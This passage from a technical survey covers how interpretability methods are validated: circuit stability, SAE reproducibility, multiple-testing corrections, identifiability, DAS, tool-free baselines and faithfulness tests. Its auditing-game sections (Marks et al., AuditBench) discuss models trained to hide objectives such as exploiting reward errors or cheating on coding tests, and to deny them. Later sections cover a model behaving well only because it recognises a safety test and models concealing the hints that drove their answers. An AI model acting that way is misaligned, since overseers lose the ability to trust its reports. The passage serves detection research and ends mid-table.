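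Méloux and colleagues found that even exact scores for a connection's importance in GPT-2 small varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With a simpler gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So a connection's importance depends on the prompt, and the gradient estimate adds noise.

Across three small language models and three tasks, J averaged 0.56 under the bootstrap, well short of 0.8. It averaged 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, which is surprising because rewording seems like the bigger change. But the paraphrase average covers only two of the three tasks, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

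Settings mattered even more. On a task where Llama 3.2 1B has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 connections. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, but they shared only three connections, giving a J of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this, because J could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. Still, seven of the smaller circuit's ten connections were missing from the larger one. The results on the other two tasks are less informative, because every circuit there disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is no reason to expect such poor explanations to be stable.

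Some of the instability can be fixed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, even if the activation a changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. They weight each gradient of the output metric M by the change in that step:

score = Σₖ (∂M/∂a at step k) × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

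Better scoring didn't remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement test, and GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. This was the task that Méloux and colleagues had not paraphrased. A user should therefore run the search separately for each template and name the templates in the claim.

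Faithfulness scores for single prompts can also be misleading. In one case the error was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger circuit. The score divides a gap by the full model's own effect, and Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually occur when that effect is close to zero. Reporting the undivided gap as well avoids these false alarms.

### How many features two SAEs share

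In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in both pairings.

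Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the number of matches only slowly, and with nine on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. The matching threshold isn't especially strict, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

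Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features across seeds, and longer training raised that proportion. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than the older design that penalises the sum of the feature values. Many unshared features had good descriptions. The description of one feature, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865, but the feature's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated.

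The missing features may matter less than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Their SAEs were smaller and they compared only decoders, so the 75% average doesn't contradict the lower figures. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Switching off unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also lay in much the same subspace of activation space in each run, although their individual directions differed.

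A user should train at least two more SAEs to check whether a particular feature reappears. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, also calculates the same similarity for two random dictionaries of equal size as a baseline. Newer training methods may also help. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports one whose dictionaries agree much better across runs. But agreement doesn't show that the features are the units the model itself uses. If merging "red" and "square" lowers the training loss, every run may learn the same merged feature, even if the model represents them separately.

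### Correcting for the number of tests

Running many tests can also produce false findings, as it did with the salmon. Suppose a user takes 50 directions in each of 12 layers and checks whether each one correlates with sentiment. That makes 600 tests. If there is nothing to find, a threshold of 0.05 should still produce about

600 × 0.05 = 30

hits. If the tests are independent, the number will usually be between 20 and 40, and the chance of getting none is about 4 in 100 trillion. A chart that highlights the 30 hits could easily look like a discovery about particular layers.

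The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/600, or about 0.000083. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a limit of 0.05 × k/600. It then accepts the last p-value that is within its limit and all those above it. Suppose these are the five smallest, and no later one is within its limit:

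| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000010 | 0.000083 | 0.000083 |
| 2 | 0.000060 | 0.000083 | 0.000167 |
| 3 | 0.000190 | 0.000083 | 0.000250 |
| 4 | 0.000300 | 0.000083 | 0.000333 |
| 5 | 0.000900 | 0.000083 | 0.000417 |

Two results pass the Bonferroni correction and four pass Benjamini-Hochberg. Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false hit at 5% or less, which suits a claim about a specific component. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false hits among the results that pass to 5%, which suits a search for candidates that the user will test again.

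Neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, so their tests aren't independent. Bonferroni remains valid but becomes stricter than necessary, and Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate only under some kinds of dependence. An alternative is to shuffle the sentiment labels 999 times and record the strongest of the 600 correlations each time. The strongest correlation with the real labels is significant only if it exceeds at least 95% of those maxima.

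The count must include tests that the user ran but didn't report. Trying five versions of the analysis on all 600 combinations makes 3,000 tests.

### When several explanations fit perfectly

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives identifiability an exact definition, based on three choices. The user chooses a distribution μ of questions about the model, such as "What will it output if this head is set to zero?", a class of admissible explanations, such as all circuits, and an error measure D. The error of an explanation e is

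L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the user has declared irrelevant. So a network's explanation can be identifiable under one set of questions but not under another.

The paper's appendix illustrates this with a tiny model. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit can contain A, B, both or neither, and anything outside the circuit is set to zero. If X is 1 half the time, the circuits give the wrong output this often:

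| Circuit | Normal runs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On normal runs, three circuits match the model perfectly (A alone, B alone, and both together). Preferring the smallest leaves A and B tied, and no neutral rule can choose between them because swapping them leaves the model unchanged. Forcing one component to 1 distinguishes the circuits, because the model then outputs 1 whatever the input, while a circuit without that component still copies X and is wrong whenever X is 0. Only the circuit with both components matches the model whichever one is forced.

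Preferring small circuits would have ruled out that answer. On normal runs, the circuit with both components also fails the minimality condition, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for rival explanations of a small network. They trained the network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They then listed every consistent way to read the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

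They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a program and looking for it in the network. XOR can be written as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and they counted 56 such formulas. They tried two formulas and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly, with at least one place for each formula.

The total of 45,543 is probably higher than the number of distinct explanations. The search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so it could count the same circuit twice, with and without a connection that makes no difference. But two different programs did fit, regardless of how the circuits are counted.

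The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is much larger but also performs far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results how many rival explanations it has. A slightly more realistic test, on a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 valid circuits in the network's last few layers alone.

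### Searching for a program inside a network

DAS, the search that sometimes succeeded through dormant pathways, is the standard way to look for a given program in larger networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains DAS with a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. The network rotates the inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, by 20° to get hidden values h₁ and h₂. It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero.

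The proposed program has one variable for each input. Suppose the network is processing (0, 1), and the user wants the first variable to take the value it has for (1, 1). The program then answers "true". Copying h₁ across gives

0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26

so the network answers "false", and the program appears to be wrong. But h₁ is a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the hidden values back by 20° separates them, and copying only the first of the rotated values makes the network answer "true", as predicted.

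DAS learns a suitable rotation while the network's weights stay fixed. Its score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the program predicts. A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many rotated values to swap.

Even a perfect score may not rule out a rival explanation. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their program had a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". When they looked more closely, they found that the part of the network that matched this variable held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

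### What flexible mappings can match

The theory behind DAS doesn't require the mapping to be a rotation, which is a restrictive kind. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted mapping can match any network perfectly to any program under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations at the chosen layer, and that each possible output can be produced by some activation there. Roughly, the mapping can then identify the input, compute the program's variables, and select an activation that gives the required answer. So the mapping does the computing, much as a large probe can learn a task by itself.

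The experiments support this. With flexible mappings, IIA exceeded 80% in small random networks and reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched the program, even though they can't do that task.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma because a linear mapping may miss information that the model stores non-linearly, while a mapping flexible enough to find it may also find things that aren't there. However, they found that as training went on, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match. Reporting IIA for mappings of several sizes, on both trained and random models, would therefore be more informative than reporting one high score.

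With ordinary rotations, the evidence is more reassuring. A blog post, *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, applied the tests that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps to a BERT model trained on the same sentence task:

| Condition | IIA |
|---|---|
| Trained model, proposed program (three seeds) | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| All weights random | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Trained model, shuffled target answers | 0.51 |
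| Trained model, program with random variables | 0.50 |

As with probes, a chance score on shuffled answers is weak evidence if the post measured it on new examples. The training loss is stronger evidence. It stayed about nine times as high for the shuffled answers as for the proposed program, so the rotation couldn't just memorise the wrong answers.

The result from randomising only the final classifier is harder to interpret. The model's F1 score on the task fell from 0.999 to 0.76, but IIA fell only from 0.952 to 0.947. The post takes this as a sign that the causal structure is in the earlier layers. But a network that often gets ordinary inputs wrong shouldn't agree with a correct program on 95% of swaps, and the search may have found swaps that compensate for the damaged classifier. The post also tried only obviously wrong programs, as its discussion acknowledges, and a plausible rival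 would be a much harder test.

### Choosing among rivals

**Restricting the class of explanations** works best when the method is too flexible. Allowing only rotations, or only linear probes, keeps the method from fitting a solution that the model itself doesn't use. But the restriction is also an assumption about how the model stores information, and a high score within the class doesn't confirm that assumption. For example, comparing only three programs can show at most that one scores higher than the other two.

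**Asking richer questions** is the better remedy when the model has several routes to the same answer. More questions can rule out explanations that fit perfectly, but can't add new ones. It was obvious which component to force in the model with two copies, but in a language model, finding an intervention that separates two rival explanations is usually the hard part. The evidence also has to vary in ways that distinguish the rivals. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, nobody can tell which one a feature tracks.

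One practical way to look for a rival explanation is to rerun the search with the strongest connections of the first circuit excluded. If the search returns another circuit that fits as well, the user can look for an intervention for which the two circuits predict different outputs. If the user finds none, reporting only one circuit would be misleading.

**Preferring the simpler explanation** is normal scientific practice, and it helps remove parts that do nothing. But simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in the XOR networks, and in the model with two copies, the simpler explanations were the wrong ones. It is also hard to justify rejecting a completely different mechanism only because it needs one more neuron.

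**Judging by usefulness** avoids the need to choose between rival explanations when the user only wants to predict or steer the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. But a useful explanation still needs a null model and a measure of spread, and it may fail outside the tested prompts. Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one sentence and patched it to encourage plural verbs, but the same patch encouraged singular verbs on another sentence.

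Usefulness is also a poor guide to whether a model has another route to a harmful answer. In the model with two copies, the circuit containing only A predicts every normal output correctly. But it also wrongly predicts that disabling A will stop the model from ever outputting 1, because it omits B, which can still produce that output.

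## Trying the method where the answer is known, and against doing without it

We know that a circuit containing only component A is an incomplete account of the two-component model because whoever built the model knows how it works. Nobody knows how a chatbot works in the same way, but a researcher can run a positive control by putting a known answer into a model and checking whether the method recovers it.

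Recovering the answer doesn't show that the method was needed. If the model reveals its secret to anyone who asks, a user will find it with or without an SAE. The second check is therefore a tool-free baseline, which is the result the same person or AI agent reaches on the same task, with the same inputs and budget, but without the method. The difference between the two results is the method's uplift.

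### Ways to plant an answer

The most certain answers come from compiled models. Tracr, a compiler that researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program is the correct explanation. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and a method may succeed on them for that reason alone. Other ways of planting an answer give up some certainty for realism:

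| What the researcher uses | What the researcher knows | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer compiled from a program | Every step of the computation | Low, because training never produces such tidy weights |
| Artificial activations, as in the tests of SAEs | The true features | Low, because no model uses the activations |
| A language model fine-tuned on a hidden rule | Which inputs decide the answer, and how | Moderate, because the model is real but the task is artificial |
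| A language model fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour | What the behaviour is, and roughly when it appears | Higher, though narrow fine-tuning may leave unusual traces |
| An ordinary model and edited prompts | Whether each edit changes the behaviour | Highest, but the internal mechanism remains unknown |

Results on artificial cases can reverse on real ones. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, studied models of tabular data, such as medical measurements. They added up the effects that an explanation assigns to each input's value and measured how well the sum reproduced the model's predictions on new data. On five artificial datasets with independent inputs, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, a method that plots the average prediction as one input varies. SHAP's R² was only 0.005 lower, but it was lower on all five.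 Theory predicts this result, since partial dependence gives the best possible sum of separate effects when the inputs are independent. On 13 real datasets, whose inputs depend on one another, SHAP's R² was 0.096 higher, and it did better on 12 of them. A user who tested both methods only on the artificial data would have picked the one that did worse on real data by this measure.

### Pando: hidden rules and unreliable self-explanations

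The most carefully controlled test of this kind for language models is *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten fields describing a car, such as brand, condition, horsepower and price, and recommends whether to buy it. The rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A two-field rule might recommend new cars under $50,000 and used cars under $20,000. The other scenarios involve choosing films and flagging policy violations. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of test inputs.

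They also controlled how the models explained themselves. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer, a third learned to give no reason, and a third learned to give a confident reason based on a different rule that shared no fields with the true one. There were 20 models for each combination of three explanation types, three scenarios and four tree depths, or 720 in total.

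An AI agent then saw ten inputs with the model's answers and had to predict the model's answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from the ten examples, sometimes with one extra source of information, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the other 90. Every agent saw the same ten examples, so any difference between agents should come from the extra information.

Two of the sources were gradient methods: the plain gradient and RelP (relevance patching), which modifies the backward calculation in the manner of layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into next-token scores, as if they came from the last layer. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another and the answer. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

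| Extra information | No reason given | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program searches for decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

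When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they gave no reason or a false one, the gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

These averages combine rules that nearly every agent could infer with rules that none could. Without explanations, RelP's lead over the examples alone was 2.2 points for one-field rules, 6.5 for two fields and 3.6 for four. With three examples instead of ten, the lead grew to about 10 points. RelP helped much more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers, which also requires working out details such as a price threshold. The fields that the agent named had an F1 score of 78.4% with RelP and 61.6% with the examples alone.

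Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in the scores each tool gave to the car fields. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% for the plain gradient, but only 2% for the logit lens. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens apparently showed that the text was about a car's brand and colour, which the agent could already read, but gave very little information about which field decided the answer.

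The failures of the other tools are less conclusive. The public SAEs were trained on Gemma before the hidden rules were added, so they may have lacked the relevant features. The circuit traces were so long that the researchers had to filter and cut them to about 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.1 may have missed useful evidence in what remained. The results apply to these tools as an agent would use them today and don't rule out better versions. Zhong and colleagues had another AI agent try 78 variations over about 25 hours, but it improved on RelP by only 1 to 2 points.

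The last row of the table comes from an ordinary program that generates decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and combines their votes. It doesn't use the model's internals, yet it roughly matches the plain gradient, and comes within 0.2 points of RelP when the explanations are false. The program has an unfair advantage because it is built on the correct assumption that the rule is a decision tree. But its score shows that GPT-5.1 could have inferred more from the examples, so some of the gradient methods' uplift may have made up for weak reasoning by the agent.

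### How much could the tool have added?

The three kinds of explanation are meant to control for what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. A user may credit a tool with revealing something hidden when a few well-chosen questions to the model would have revealed it too. The problem extends beyond artificial rules. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models and had an AI agent look for them. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the more often the agent found the bias without access to the model's internals (rank correlation 0.79). A white-box tool tested only on the models that mentioned their biases most often would have had little left to reveal.

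Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the questions and answers the user has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the model's answer to a new input X. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The quantity I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. The unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip contains about 0.69 of them. If the tool adds 0.005 nats, then

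√(0.005 / 2) = √0.0025 = 0.05

so it can't raise the best achievable accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. If it only repeats what the user could already work out, I is zero and so is the possible gain.

The actual gain is often well below the limit. Suppose the transcript makes "yes" 60% likely, so the best guess is right 60% of the time. The tool's output then raises this probability to 80% in half of the cases and lowers it to 40% in the other half. The best guess is now right 80% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second, or 70% overall. This is a gain of 10 points, while the formula's limit is 21 points for the 0.086 or so nats that the tool added. If the tool had instead moved the probability to 70% in half of the cases and 50% in the other half, the gain would have been zero, because "yes" would still have been a best guess in every case.

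The limit applies to the best possible predictor, and a real agent can improve by more. For example, even when I is zero, a tool might present familiar information in a form that the agent handles better. So a measured uplift doesn't by itself prove that the tool found something inside the model. To make that claim, a user should keep strengthening the tool-free baseline, with better prompts, more reasoning or a purpose-built program, until it stops improving.

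### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour or objective and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in its reward system. Some of the successful teams used SAEs, but all three also had the model's training data, which the fourth team lacked, so their success can't be credited to SAEs alone.

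In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play the same game many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. After each investigation, the agent submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

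The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone. The most helpful tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. It had a second model write many texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They raised the average on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

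One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But the text-continuation tool succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so a user who had that tool would have had no reason to train an SAE. How useful the SAE looks therefore depends on the baseline. The text-continuation tool also had help from a second model, which the chatting agent didn't have, and a strict comparison would count those extra calls.

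A lack of uplift is also ambiguous, because uplift depends on the agent as well as the tool. For a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the SAE displayed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw them but kept asking general coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar lapses with evidence obtained without tools, and concluded that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator. A user can separate the two problems by checking first whether the tool's output contains the answer, and then whether the agent finds it.

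With ten guesses, the agent could also be right by chance. The negative control is to run it on the original model, with nothing planted, and count how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours.

### CHIVE: behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals, because fine-tuning adds something to the model that is unrelated to the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of tools on behaviours that arose naturally. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on real user conversations, picks out odd responses, and has an AI agent edit the prompt to find what causes them.

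One prompt contained a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. When asked to explain the code, Gemma 3 27B claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had apparently misled it, because when the investigator renamed them a and b and left the arithmetic unchanged, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

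For each edit, the question is whether it would make the behaviour at least 30 percentage points more or less common, and the true answer has been measured. Karvonen and colleagues counted "yes" as correct if the edit had moved the rate by 50 points or more and "no" as correct if it had moved it by 15 or less, and they dropped the cases in between. The wrong suggestions are plausible, because the investigator thought each was worth testing. The scoring did not use the investigator's written explanations, because many may be partly wrong.

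A second AI agent then tried to answer the questions without running the edits. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. One tool was an SAE with feature descriptions. The others were an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 questions about Gemma:

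| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools clearly hurt Gemini's performance. The result was the same on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. It also didn't change when the agents were allowed more tool calls, or when another AI model spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings. The researchers can't rule out a benefit so small that a user would hardly notice it.

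The agent did read the tools' output and change its answers in response. With the NLA, Opus answered more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. Overall, its accuracy fell by about two points.

The NLA's descriptions sometimes helped Opus predict how Gemma would respond to an edited prompt. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus had to estimate how likely Gemma was to change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma knew about MiniLM's limitation, so Opus lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%, and the edit made no difference. In another case, the descriptions misled Opus. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user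 hadn't named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc", the default value for an unrelated tool in the same prompt. From the transcript alone, Opus had leaned towards the correct prediction that changing the default would matter. It wrongly concluded the opposite after reading the NLA's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because they show what is present in the activations but seldom how one thing leads to another. The output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the transcript. The NLA's output stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that had an effect, but also for 30% of those that had none. Adding these clues to the agent's own prediction improved the AUROC by 0.001.

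This also suggests why the same tools succeed in auditing games. If a model is hiding a secret word, an investigator can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. But when the cause is a parameter name in the prompt, the investigator would expect that concept to be active anyway, so finding it doesn't show that it caused the behaviour. If a tool helps investigators find planted behaviours, that is therefore weak evidence that it will explain natural ones.

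### Does the test favour behavioural methods?

CHIVE gets its answers by editing prompts, so a user could settle any of its questions the same way. One of the paper's authors, evidently Samuel Marks, argues in a comment on the team's blog post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that this leaves out the cases where access to the model's internals should matter most. For example, a model may behave well only because it has recognised a safety test, without saying so. A user could make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model still behaves well, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. A model may also recognise flaws in an answer that are too subtle for people to notice.

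Marks still thinks CHIVE was a fair test in which the tools could have helped, and considers them less reliable after seeing the results. The test also let agents read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. So the result isn't evidence against activation patching or steering.

The objection is sound, but it only limits the evidence against the tools and provides none in their favour. It also relies on cases where nobody can check the tool's answer. The blog post adds that claims about what a model believed usually imply something testable. For example, "The model saw the bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have used the bypass when it thought doing so was illegitimate. If a tool is poor at predicting such things when researchers can check, it is hard to see why they should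 trust it more in cases they can't check.

Another defence of these tools is that they are meant to suggest explanations, which the user then tests by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tried a tool-free baseline for this use too. They took four published cases in which an NLA had led researchers to the cause of a strange behaviour, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so their wording may have helped. Still, before crediting a tool with a surprising idea, a user should check whether a language model would have suggested it anyway.

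### Steering and classification

Tool-free baselines are just as important when the aim is to control a model or classify its activations. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean

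3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

which counts as zero if any rating is zero, so a method can't win by repeating "baseball" forever. Simply telling the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive. They also lost at detecting concepts, where one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

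Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor feature labels partly explain why SAE steering did badly in *AxBench*. That comparison relied on feature descriptions written by a language model. They instead matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, SAE steering then came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, but it still trailed prompting.

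This is good evidence that the earlier test underrated SAE features, but it doesn't show that they match fine-tuning. The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, probably because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have too. The new procedure also used thousands of labelled posts, so a comparison with equal inputs would give the same posts to the simple method of subtracting averages. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still scores higher than SAEs, despite the title's claim that they "can outperform simple baselines".

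For classification, Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025. They trained probes on SAE features and on ordinary activations under difficult conditions, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, as any reasonable method will when enough datasets and methods are compared. So the researchers used validation data to choose the best probe for each task, once from a set of ordinary probes and once from a set that also included SAE probes. Adding the SAE probes did not consistently improve the results. A user can copy this design to test whether adding any tool to the existing options improves the final result.

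### Scrambling the explanation

A test of explanations can itself be faulty. If a nonsensical explanation would score just as high, the score doesn't measure the quality of the explanation. As a control, researchers can scramble the explanation while keeping its appearance, then score it again.

Selbæk and Hammer added up an explanation's effects to imitate a model, then repeated the test with the effects scrambled. Suppose an explanation shows that a high price counts strongly against a car and a low price slightly in its favour. The scrambled version keeps the same effects but assigns them to the wrong prices. For SHAP, scrambling lowered R² from 0.798 to −0.416, which is much worse than always guessing the model's average prediction. So their score depends on how the explanation matches effects to values.

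Five established quality measures were then tested on the same pairs of intact and scrambled explanations. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether replacing the inputs marked as important changes the output, ranked the intact version higher 99.8% of the time. Infidelity, which is meant to check how well an explanation predicts the effect of small changes to the input, did so only 34.7% of the time. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs did so 28% and 29% of the time. A user who chose explanations by any of the last three measures would usually have picked the scrambled one. These experiments used tabular models, not language models, but the control takes little enough computation to run on any score.

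With language models, the user can swap explanations between cases. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) gave an auditor the right policy passage together with internal evidence from a different passage, in the usual format. This separates the effect of the evidence's content from the effect of having any evidence at all. Suppose an agent scores 75% without a tool, 80% with it and 79% with swapped output. Then four of the five points gained don't depend on what the tool found. Perhaps the longer prompt made the agent reason more carefully.

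The swap has to remove the information that makes the scores useful. In a test like Pando, exchanging the gradient scores of two inputs to the same model would leave most of that information in place, because the same few fields decide both answers. The user would have to take the scores from a model with a different hidden rule.

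## Testing explanations given in words

Explanations in plain English are the easiest to follow, and readers are probably least likely to doubt them. Relying on a model's own explanation means assuming that the text either helped produce the answer or reports what did, and only the second is possible if the model wrote the text after answering. Relying on a second model to describe the first one's activations means assuming that the description comes from those activations, not from the input text or the second model's general knowledge.

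### Planting a hint

The planted-hint test gives the answer a cause that the researcher controls, then checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask each question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with one added sentence that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the questions on which the answer moved to that option.
4. Count how many of the explanations give the hint as a reason.
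5. Make the same count for questions on which the hint changed nothing.

Turpin and colleagues used such hints in 2023 and found that models followed them without mentioning them in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length, and these models mentioned the hint in only a minority of cases.

In 2026, Eftekharizadeh tested four small open models on 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each question included the added sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. After answering, the models had to continue the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because".

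| Model | Rise in answers matching the hint | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30 points | 1.8% or less |
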